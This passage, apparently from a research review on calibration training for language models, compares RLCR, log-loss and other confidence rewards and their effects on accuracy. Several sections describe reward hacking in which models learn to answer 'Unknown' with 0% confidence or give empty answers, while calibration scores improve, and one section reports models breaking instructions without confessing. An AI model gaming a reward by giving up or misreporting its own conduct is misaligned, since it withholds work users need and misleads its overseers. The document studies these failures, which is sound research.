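On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the Brier term reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this, since the model has a less than even chance of being right on more of the hard questions. Examples from the last training step fit this pattern. On one question, all eight rollouts named the same company, with 60% or 70% confidence. On another, six rollouts answered "Unknown" or something similar with 0% confidence, and two answered "Hog" with 60% and 70%. On a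 third, all eight gave up.

On DeepMath, the model gave up on every question, even those it could learn to solve about half the time. This is probably because it was right only 16% of the time when reinforcement learning began. Giving up was then the better choice on most questions, and the model may have learned to do that before it learned the mathematics. Once every rollout is "Unknown" with 0% confidence, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO provides no learning signal and the model keeps giving up.

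But a low starting point doesn't always lead to collapse. On BigMath, another mathematics set, the same model started at 25%. After training with the doubled Brier term, it got 32% of the hard questions right, the same as with correctness-only training, although in theory it should have given up on many of them. A newer model, Qwen3-4B, didn't collapse on DeepMath either. On HotpotQA-Modified, however, it gave up on 53% of hard questions after training with the doubled term, compared with 6% after correctness-only training, and its accuracy on them was 14% instead of 21%. Tan and colleagues don't settle what determines whether a model learns to give up on hard questions.

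RLCR's thin margin also seems to matter in practice. Qwen3-4B gave up on 27% of the hard questions before training and 25% after RLCR, and its accuracy on those questions was two points lower than with correctness-only training. But with Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, RLCR cut the rate of giving up from 42% to 3% and led to higher accuracy than correctness-only training. Each reward has only one reported run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

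Damani and colleagues ran a cleaner test in which no amount of skill could remove the uncertainty. Each task had five options with hidden probabilities. The model saw zero to five random draws and had to either predict the next one or give up by answering −1 with confidence 0. With RLCR, the model attempted predictions and was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. With log loss in place of the Brier term, it gave up on nearly every task, and its accuracy and calibration error were both zero. At a 34% chance of success, a prediction with accurate confidence earns an expected reward of 0.12 under RLCR and −0.30 under log loss, while giving up earns 0 under both, so the result matches the theory. The prompt also told the model how to give up, so it didn't have to discover that option during training.

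Removing the correctness reward altogether is worse. Damani and colleagues took a model that had reached 63.0% accuracy on HotpotQA after training on correctness alone, then continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. The model began giving empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. It did the same on six datasets it hadn't been trained on, including some where it had previously done well.

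In another experiment, log loss seemed to do little harm. Damani and colleagues used it in place of the Brier term in their main HotpotQA training and got 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. They saw no evidence of hacking and suggest that whether it occurs depends on the data and the size of the model. However, their test questions came with both needed passages, while two thirds of the training questions lacked at least one, so the test was least able to detect giving up on the kinds of questions where it was most likely. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with log loss and correctness, accuracy fell by only four points on easy questions but nearly halved on hard ones, from 21% to 11%. Damani and colleagues could easily have missed a similar pattern, though their model's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, at 53.6%, was about the same as after correctness-only training.

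### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to use a bounded scoring rule and make the correctness reward large enough to outweigh it. With the Brier score, the score's weight must be no greater than the reward for a right answer. RLCR uses the largest weight this allows. Halving that weight would raise the expected reward for an answer with a 10% chance of being right, reported honestly, from 0.01 to 0.055, but it would also halve the penalty for misstating confidence. Tan and colleagues tested weights of 1 and 2 but nothing smaller.

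Log loss needs two changes. The modified version keeps confidence at least 1/202 away from 0 and 1, which limits the penalty, and multiplies the log term by about 0.19 so that the correctness reward outweighs it. This prevented hacking on both datasets. Accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified was 63%, 42% and 21% from easy to hard, almost the same as with correctness-only training. But self-assessment on the hard questions was weaker than with RLCR, with a calibration error of 0.19 against 0.14 and an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.78.

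Tan and colleagues also tried other non-hackable rewards that vary in how severely they penalize overconfidence. Under one of the most lenient, an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.06, but training with it left a calibration error of 0.34 on the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions. Under the most severe, the same attempt has an expected reward of 0.005. Training with that reward left a calibration error of 0.13 on those questions, but overall accuracy on DeepMath was only 26%, against 42% for correctness-only training. The theory doesn't predict the lower accuracy, because failing on purpose never earns more reward than an honest attempt.

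They attribute this to the model starting out overconfident. A severe penalty therefore favoured its low-confidence answers, which were less often right, and left it with fewer right answers to learn from. A reward can therefore be safe at its optimum and still slow learning during training. One moderately lenient version did slightly better than RLCR on both measures, with 43% accuracy on DeepMath and a calibration error of 0.12 on the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions, so the Brier score may not be the best choice.

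A developer can also keep the calibration reward from influencing the answer by applying it only to the words in which the model analyses its uncertainty and states its confidence. Damani and colleagues did this with the Brier-only reward, again starting from the model with 63.0% accuracy. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but AUROC was 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR, and calibration error was 0.08, against 0.03. The model became less confident without getting much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model that has just finished correctness-only training may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other.

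*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues the opposite, that the two goals interfere because the training updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Its method, DCPO, has the model produce an answer and a confidence but trains the two separately. In the reported results on mathematics and code, DCPO's accuracy was similar to GRPO's, and its calibration was better than that of the other methods tested. Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule, so honest confidence isn't guaranteed to earn the highest reward. Separate training removes the incentive to spoil an answer, but whether it weakens self-assessment seems to depend on how developers do it.

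When both passages are missing, a user may want the model to give up and reply "not enough information." A developer can deliberately reward abstaining and choose the confidence below which the model should abstain. Doubling the Brier term sets that threshold at 50% as a side effect, which the developer may not notice.

### Why calibration scores miss it

On the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions, every standard measure of self-assessment improves as the Qwen2.5 model gives up more often.

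| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Correctness only | 21% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 20% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Doubled Brier term | 10% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Correctness plus log loss | 2% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

AUROC usually reveals when a model has merely lowered its confidence across the board, but it doesn't help here. If a model answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence and attempts only the questions on which its confidence is high, its wrong answers are very easy to recognize. As a result, the model that got 2% right ranks best of the five on the last three columns.

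Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. Across all difficulties, the model trained with the doubled Brier term was right 28.6% of the time, slightly more than the 27.9% it started with, while its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.04. A developer who saw only those figures would miss that accuracy had fallen from 12% to 10% on hard questions while rising from 44% to 53% on easy ones. Correctness-only training would have raised accuracy on the hard questions to 21%.

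A fall in calibration error on hard questions therefore means little without the accuracy on those questions, preferably alongside the accuracy of a model trained only for correctness. It also helps to compare the average RLCR reward, which is accuracy minus the Brier score. On the hard questions, this is 0.043 for the RLCR model, 0.033 for the model trained with the doubled Brier term and 0.005 for the one trained with log loss, which ranks the three correctly. However, the differences are tiny because RLCR itself gives so little reward for correct answers to hard questions.

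## Whether a model can tell that it is failing

A reward that encourages honest confidence reduces overconfidence only if the model has evidence of its own failures. A model can improve its Brier score by lowering its confidence on all questions of a kind it usually fails, or by getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so a better score doesn't show which change training produced.

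### Lowering confidence and sorting answers

A standard decomposition, which *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits to Murphy's work on forecasts in 1973, separates the two. The derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) starts by grouping answers by stated confidence. Let $p_k$ be the confidence stated in group $k$, $w_k$ the group's share of all answers, and $q_k$ the share of the group that is right. The average Brier score in the group is

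$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

Only the first term on the right-hand side depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when $p_k = q_k$. That is why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Averaging over the groups, weighted by their size, splits the Brier score into three parts:

$$Brier = reliability - resolution + uncertainty$$

Reliability is the weighted average of $(p_k-q_k)^2$, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution is the weighted average of $(q_k-\bar{y})^2$, where $\bar{y}$ is the model's overall accuracy. It is high when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels, so that stated confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, which depends only on overall accuracy.

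Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions and gets 20 right. It states 95% confidence in 50 of its answers, of which 15 are right, and 85% in the other 50, of which 5 are right. Training then lowers every stated confidence by 65 points, to 30% and 20%. The table compares this model with one that has the same accuracy but separates right answers from wrong ones better. The second model states 80% confidence in 20 answers, of which 16 are right, and 5% in the other 80, of which 4 are right.

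| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.493 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.643 | 0.66 |
| Every confidence lowered by 65 points | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.155 | 0.66 |
| Better sorting | 0 | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.070 | 0.88 |

Lowering all of the model's confidence ratings cuts its Brier score by three quarters, but the model gets no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

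Gains of this kind are largest on hard tasks. If a model always states 100% confidence and has accuracy $a$, switching to a constant confidence of $a$ lowers its Brier score by $(1-a)^2$. Telling its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly can then lower the score by at most another $a(1-a)$. The first reduction is 0.64 at 20% accuracy and 0.04 at 80%, while the second is at most 0.16 at both. A large fall in the Brier score on tasks the model mostly fails is therefore weak evidence that it has learned to recognize its mistakes.

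Finlay and colleagues observed something close to a pure shift in one variant they tested, in which a 30-billion-parameter model stated its confidence before working on each mathematics problem. Its calibration error was 0.023, against 0.162 after correctness-only training, and its Brier score was 0.143, against 0.166. But its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence separated the problems it got right from those it got wrong barely better than chance. The model got 82.8% of the problems right, so stating 82.8% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.142. RLCR, which asks for confidence after the answer, brought the Brier score to 0.110 and AUROC to 0.807 on the same problems, so it was possible to separate right answers from wrong ones there.

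The evidence is less clear on the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions that Tan and colleagues used. The RLCR model answered 20% of them correctly and had a Brier score of 0.16, the same score it would have had by stating 20% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC of 0.78 shows that it tended to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but its remaining calibration error cancelled the benefit to its Brier score.

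### Does judging an answer take the same skill as producing it?

Kruger and Dunning proposed an explanation for why the least skilled people overestimate themselves. If it also applies to language models, models should fail to tell their right answers from their wrong ones where they are least competent. The argument has four premises.

1. Producing a right answer takes certain knowledge.
2. Recognizing whether an answer is right takes the same knowledge.
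3. Someone who answers wrongly lacks that knowledge.
4. Someone who sees nothing wrong with an answer is confident in it.

People who answer wrongly will therefore tend to be confident. Kruger and Dunning's example was grammar, where writing a correct sentence takes the same knowledge as spotting an incorrect one.

An experiment by Kim and Kang suggests that small models do have trouble telling right answers from plausible wrong ones. They wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability that the answer was right. On average, the models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and gave the wrong answer more in 22%. The models could still reject an absurd answer, since they gave the reference answer to a different question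 a confidence of only 0.18.

When a model got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the right one. Even the spelling of a right answer affected confidence more than correctness did. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than an accepted alternative. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, no calibration training and no chance to reason first, so the result describes the confidence they state by default and may understate how accurate it could become with training.

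The argument is weaker than it looks, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A model that can't solve an equation may still be able to substitute a proposed solution and see that it doesn't fit, and a coding agent can run a test. A wrong answer also doesn't always mean missing knowledge, since a model that solves a problem in three attempts out of ten has the knowledge but doesn't always use it correctly.

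The assumption that people are confident when they see nothing wrong describes a habit, and a calibration reward can directly change that habit in a model. A model may find nothing wrong with its answers to one kind of question, but if only 20% of them are right, training can teach it to give them 20% confidence. That would fix the overconfidence without the model having to tell which answers are right.

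### Signs of failure that take no expertise

A more basic objection is that there are often signs of failure that have little to do with the content of the answer. Someone who speaks no Portuguese can't grade an essay in Portuguese, but knows they couldn't write a good one. For a model, the signs might be an unfamiliar name in the question, unusually long reasoning, or different answers on repeated attempts.

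Length alone is surprisingly informative about whether an answer is right. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Features of the solution's length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.57 for the probabilities of the words the model had written. Longer solutions were wrong more often. In programming, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports 0.66 from the length of the task description.

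Agreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question tends to work better still. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with stated confidence. Both had a calibration error of about 0.04, but agreement had more than twice the resolution. The two measures covered different sets of questions, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Measuring agreement also takes more compute, because the model has to answer each question many times.

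These cues show that a task is difficult for the model, or that the model has no settled answer. They are less useful when the model has settled on a wrong answer. For example, when a model has memorized an outdated fact, a question about it contains no unfamiliar names, and the model reasons briefly and gives the same answer every time.

### Knowing which tasks fail and knowing which attempt failed

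A model that knows which kinds of task it fails has task-level self-knowledge, which is enough to state its average success rate on each kind. It needs attempt-level self-knowledge to tell its successful attempts from its failures, for example by noticing that a step in its working doesn't follow.

Task-level knowledge matters more than attempt-level knowledge where the model is least competent. If the model fails nearly every attempt at a task, low confidence on every attempt is close to ideal, and there are few successes to pick out. Attempt-level knowledge is most valuable on tasks the model solves about half the time.

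Ordinary AUROC mixes a model's ability to recognize hard questions with its ability to recognize its own wrong answers. It compares the model's confidence in right and wrong answers across all questions, so a model can score well just by being less confident on hard ones. A within-question AUROC compares only right and wrong answers to the same question, which removes that advantage.

Kadavath and colleagues looked for both kinds in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They showed a model a proposed answer and measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. These predictions worked well on familiar kinds of question but were poorly calibrated on new tasks. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues likewise found that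 simple classifiers built on an unchanged model carried over poorly to new tasks, and they trained a separate model to judge correctness.

Such a classifier, or probe, reads the numbers inside a model at one point in the text. It can reveal evidence of failure even if the model never states it. The programming paper above applied one to 444 tasks, just before the model wrote any code. The probe predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 when predicting from the length of the task description. Because the model had written nothing yet, the probe must have detected task-level knowledge rather than a mistake in the code.

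In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested probes on reasoning models across easy and hard factual questions. They trained a probe on TriviaQA, using the model's hidden states after it finished reasoning and before it answered, then applied the probe to three other datasets without retraining. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Calibration error of stated confidence | Calibration error of the probe |
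|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The model's stated confidence becomes less calibrated as accuracy falls, but the probe's estimates stay close to the truth. So the model's internal state contains information about likely failure even on questions it mostly gets wrong. On EntityQuestions, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.91. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 there despite its huge calibration error, so a good part of the problem was that the stated numbers were too high.

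The evidence is weaker on SimpleQA, the hardest set. The study's second model, Ministral-3-8B, answered 6.1% of those questions correctly. The AUROC was 0.63 ± 0.05 for the model's probe and 0.53 for its stated confidence. The probe can indicate that nearly all these answers are wrong, but it only weakly distinguishes the few that are right.

Even on easier questions, the probe only weakly distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. When Xi and colleagues used the probe to choose among several answers to a question, it did about as well as taking the most common answer. In one case, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The right answer was Glasgow. The probe gave York 66%, which is lower but still too high to signal an error.

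Xi and colleagues then replaced the confidence stated in the model's own responses with the probe's estimates and trained the model's base version on the edited responses. On unfamiliar datasets, the calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.11. It fell slightly further, to 0.10, when they labeled every answer to a question with the probe's average estimate for that question. Averaging did no harm, presumably because the differences between attempts were mostly noise.

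Kirin found a somewhat stronger signal about individual attempts in logic puzzles. A probe that read the first 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the model's reasoning, in responses that hadn't yet stated an answer, had an AUROC of 0.76 across questions. On a second set of questions, the model's word probabilities and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe, so much of the signal may have reflected question difficulty. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong response to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. This finding comes from one small model and one type of puzzle, and the same test on grade-school mathematics was inconclusive.

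Models don't fully use even task-level evidence when they state confidence. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) looked for groups of similar questions on which a model was consistently overconfident or underconfident. It found such groups in many pairings of twelve models with four benchmarks, though some models were off by about the same amount everywhere. Where the groups differed, their errors could cancel out in the overall figures, and correcting confidence by type of question worked better than applying one correction to every answer with the same stated confidence.

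### What a calibration reward draws out

Damani and colleagues' results suggest that RLCR mostly trains a model to express information it already has. After correctness-only training, a model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA, no better than chance, but the probability it assigned to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72. The RLCR model's stated confidence reached 0.69, still below the 0.72 available without any calibration reward.

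On mathematics, RLCR's stated confidence did not capture all the available evidence about whether a solution was correct. A 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained to judge solutions from the model rewarded only for correctness, had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR's stated confidence. RLCR matched the classifier only after the model was trained on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 analysed the uncertainty in a solution. Without that training, the model's analyses were generic and seldom referred to particular steps.

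Damani and colleagues tested whether the written analysis informs the confidence by training classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. They gave one set of classifiers the correctness-only model's solutions and the other set the RLCR model's solutions and analyses, with the stated confidence removed. The classifiers given the analyses did better at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but there was little difference at 7 billion.

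The analysis therefore seems to make existing evidence easier to use without adding much new evidence. A small classifier needs the analysis to identify the doubtful step, but a larger one can find it in the solution. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of classifiers also read different solutions. In a more direct test, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, and its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The correctness-only model had an error of 0.37, so the RLCR model kept most of its improvement without the analysis.

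They also checked whether the model's confidence depends on the attempt or only on the question. Its confidence varied more when it answered a question 16 times from scratch than when it analysed one fixed solution 16 times, so it depended partly on the solution. This doesn't prove that the model could tell which attempts were right, because the analysis doesn't show whether correct solutions received higher confidence.

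### Mistakes that look like knowledge

Errors that come from wrong or outdated memory are probably the hardest for a model to detect. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compares several ways of weakening a model, including shrinking it, cutting its reasoning short and degrading part of its memory. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in overconfidence. Partial or outdated memory caused much more overconfidence than either complete ignorance or answering from supplied evidence. Self-assessment therefore may not simply get worse as competence falls, and a model that has never encountered a subject may be easier to calibrate than one that partly remembers it.

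Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, show why training may not help with such errors. They trained ten small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the predictions that a probe read from the models had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics absent from the training set.

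This result is less successful than it looks, because the models had often learned to predict the consistency of their output instead of its accuracy. Yax and colleagues also measured consistency, which is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on other medical topics, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the result of blind guessing among four options. Yet its real accuracy was near zero on many questions, because it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

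The exception was arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions and the model's predictions had a 0.99 correlation with its accuracy. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn its track record on familiar material, as an outside observer could, but elsewhere has to rely on how settled it is on an answer. They argue that a model may be unable to detect its own firmly held false beliefs, since it has access to its beliefs but not to the truth. However, their models answered without reasoning, and a model that worked through the question might sometimes find a contradiction.

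OpenAI ran into the same limit when it trained a model to admit misconduct. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers a request and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A reward model scores the report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a fault.

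In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then admitted this in its report. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in only 4.4% of cases on average. That figure appears to be a share of all responses, including those that followed the instructions, so the share of violations that went unreported would be higher.

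Almost all the failures to confess came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't realized it was making. This fits the evidence from probes. While writing the letter, the model had noted in its reasoning that the word counts might not be exact, so a reward for honesty could encourage it to report that doubt. When a model confidently misremembers a fact, it may have no such doubt to report.

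## Training on tasks the model mostly fails

Even when a model has evidence that it is failing, training has to make its stated confidence depend on that evidence. Training on hard tasks offers the best chance of this, but GRPO can't lower confidence on a question unless the model already states less confidence in some attempts than in others.

### What four wrong answers can teach

Suppose a model tries a question four times and is wrong every time. It states a confidence of 0.9 on three attempts and 0.8 on the fourth. RLCR gives these attempts an average reward of −0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

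| Attempt | Outcome | Confidence | RLCR reward | Reward minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.04 | −0.58 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.04 | −0.58 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.04 | −0.58 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.8 | −0.64 | +0.13 | +1.73 |

Training makes the fourth attempt more likely, so the model becomes a little less confident on this question.

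If the model states 0.9 confidence in all four failed attempts, each earns −0.81. GRPO updates the model using differences in reward between attempts, so this penalty, though large, leaves the model as overconfident as before because it is the same for every attempt.

The size of the improvement doesn't affect the final score either. If the fourth attempt stated 0.1, it would earn −0.01, but its final score would still be +1.73 because the standard deviation grows with the gap. A model that states 0.8 much more often than 0.1 will therefore tend to lower its stated confidence in small steps.

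One right answer can make the model learn the opposite. Suppose the first attempt is right, still at 0.9 confidence, and the other three are wrong as before. The right attempt scores +1.72, the two wrong ones at 0.9 score −0.65 each, and the wrong one at 0.8 scores −0.43. The three attempts at 0.9 total +0.42, so training on this group pushes the model to state 0.9 on a question it gets right a quarter of the time. These errors largely average out, since the right answer will sometimes be the one at 0.8, but they make learning slow and noisy.

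### A narrow range of starting confidence

Groups with little or no variety are common because models rarely state low confidence before calibration training. Wang and colleagues call a model's starting distribution of confidence its confidence prior, and they proved two results about it.

The first concerns how fast training can change the prior. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The model sets $\pi_i$ through an internal score $\eta_i$, and training pushes on that score with a force of

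$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Training only weakly pushes the model towards a confidence value it rarely states, even if that value would score much better. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right, and states 0.9 confidence 99% of the time and 0.2 the other 1%. The average Brier penalty is 0.65 at 0.9 confidence and 0.16 at 0.2, but the push towards 0.2 is only 0.005. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.12, about 25 times stronger. When the model makes eight attempts per question, a value with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt is missing from 92% of the groups of eight.

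The second result shows the least that a narrow range of stated confidence can add to a model's expected Brier score. If a model's chance of being right is $p$ and its stated confidence never comes within $\delta$ of $p$, its expected score is at least $p(1-p)+\delta^2$. For example, a model that has a 20% chance of success but never states less than 70% has an expected score of at least 0.41, compared with 0.16 if it stated 20%.

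Training could still lower confidence despite both results. The first treats each confidence value as a separate choice, but a real model that learns to output 0.8 may also become more likely to output 0.7. Tan and colleagues' small Qwen2.5 model also started far too confident on hard questions, and RLCR still removed most of its calibration error on them.

Wang and colleagues saw less progress when they trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 mathematics questions. With RLCR and two related methods, the model gave fewer than 5.3 different confidence values on average in a group of eight attempts. On two mathematics tests, the RLCR model's accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. It was mildly underconfident on MATH-500 and overconfident by 23 points on MinervaMath, so the hard-easy effect remained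 after calibration training.

Wang and colleagues argue that the model earns the reward by moving its stated confidence between a few high values, without learning which answers are wrong. During training, calibration error fell for all three methods while AUROC dropped from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. In testing, however, the RLCR model's AUROC averaged 0.82 over eight mathematics sets, up from 0.72 before reinforcement learning, though on MinervaMath it rose only from 0.61 to 0.62.

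The choice of training groups may partly explain both findings. For these three methods, Wang and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which discards any group whose attempts are all right or all wrong. With a calibration reward, this removes the groups that give the clearest reason to lower confidence, so questions that the model failed on all eight attempts had no influence on its confidence. Dynamic sampling could also have lowered the AUROC measured during training by removing the questions on which success or failure is easiest to predict.

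### A supervised warm-up

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, widens the model's range of confidence before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program grades the answers. Each answer then gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 10 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.60 for the right ones and 0.10 for the wrong ones. The average target is 0.20, so the targets match the success rate overall while still being higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

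The researchers replace the model's stated confidence in the answers with these targets. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, they pick an equal number of answers for each of 100 target values. The model learns to state confidence from all of these answers, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't copy its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning then follows as usual.

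The table compares RLCR with and without the warm-up on five datasets where RLCR alone left large errors. MinervaMath contains mathematics problems like those in the training data. LiveBench covers general reasoning, and the other three contain factual questions.

| Test set | Accuracy: RLCR | With warm-up | Calibration error: RLCR | With warm-up | AUROC: RLCR | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
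| MinervaMath | 51.8% | 51.9% | 23.1% | 12.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| LiveBench | 31.8% | 42.3% | 29.1% | 7.8% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| WebQuestions | 25.1% | 24.6% | 56.1% | 36.3% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| NQOpen | 23.3% | 23.8% | 52.4% | 30.9% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| PopQA | 21.3% | 21.2% | 47.9% | 32.2% | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The model became much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones only on MinervaMath. On the factual questions, it mostly became less confident overall, and its calibration error was still larger than its accuracy. About half of the improvement on LiveBench came from answering more questions correctly.

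The results held up when Wang and colleagues repeated the RLCR and DCPO experiments with three random seeds. The warm-up also improved average calibration for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. However, generating 50 answers per question for the warm-up took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 they report for an RLCR run. Generating only ten answers per question reduces this to about 32 GPU-hours.

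The warm-up can't replace reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that the model gets 95% right, the warm-up alone raised calibration error from 3% to 31%, presumably because the balanced examples trained it to report low confidence in easy answers. RLCR then brought the error back down to 3%. On general reasoning, the warm-up alone lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, and RLCR raised it to 0.71.

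Whether the wider range causes the improvement is less clear. The warm-up also directly teaches the model to give more accurate confidence values, which could be enough to explain it. When Wang and colleagues compared balanced with unbalanced examples, balancing cut the share of confidence values at the extremes from 76% to 14% but slightly worsened the Brier score and AUROC. However, they made this comparison only before reinforcement learning, and the wider range should help during that stage.

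Balancing also leaves few examples of complete failure. An answer gets a target of zero only if the model missed the question all 50 times, and such answers make up 1% of the warm-up data. Together, balancing and dynamic sampling give the model very little practice on tasks it can't do at all.

### Does lower confidence cost accuracy?

If a calibration reward also made models less accurate, the loss would matter most on hard tasks, where right answers are already scarce. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* gives a mathematical reason to expect such a loss. Suppose a model is overconfident on a question but tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Training can lower its average confidence by making the high-confidence responses less likely. Those responses are more often right, so accuracy falls too.

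In the paper's notation, $R$ is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, $\phi$ is the confidence in the response, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a gap between average confidence $c$ and average accuracy. The overlap between the update that improves accuracy and the update that improves calibration is

$$\langle \nabla J_{acc}, \nabla J_{cal} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,Cov(R,\phi)$$

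For an overconfident model, the penalty grows with confidence, so the first factor is negative. If correct responses have higher confidence, the covariance is positive and the updates partly oppose each other.

This conflict is weaker than it sounds. When every attempt at a task fails, $R$ never varies, so the covariance is zero and there is no conflict. A model can also state lower confidence in the same answer, which doesn't change its accuracy. The proof is about a question's average confidence, whereas RLCR scores each answer separately. At 90% confidence, RLCR's Brier term subtracts 0.81 for a wrong answer and only 0.01 for a right one, so for an overconfident model this term also favours right answers.

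The paper's method, DCPO, avoids the conflict by training the answer and the stated confidence separately. The target for the confidence combines whether that answer was right with the share of right answers in the group. The group's share makes learning less noisy. In the earlier example with one right answer in four, a target of 25% for every attempt would correctly favour the attempt at 0.8. The model still needs each answer's own result to learn which attempts were right. When the researchers left that result out of the target, average calibration error on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.13 to 0.21.

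Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule, which matters on hard tasks. The reward penalizes the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target, so a model does best by stating the median target, which can differ from the average. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time, can't tell which attempts succeeded, and is given targets that average its success rate with each attempt's result (0% or 100%). The target is then 15% for wrong answers and 65% for right ones. Because most answers are wrong, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating 15%, half its real chance of success.

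On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test with only 30 problems, accuracy was 40.0% after correctness-only training, 32.8% after RLCR and 41.6% after DCPO. Calibration error was 0.52, 0.22 and 0.19, respectively. The accuracy gap between RLCR and correctness-only training was smaller across all five benchmarks, where RLCR averaged 56.5% and the correctness-only model averaged 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence.

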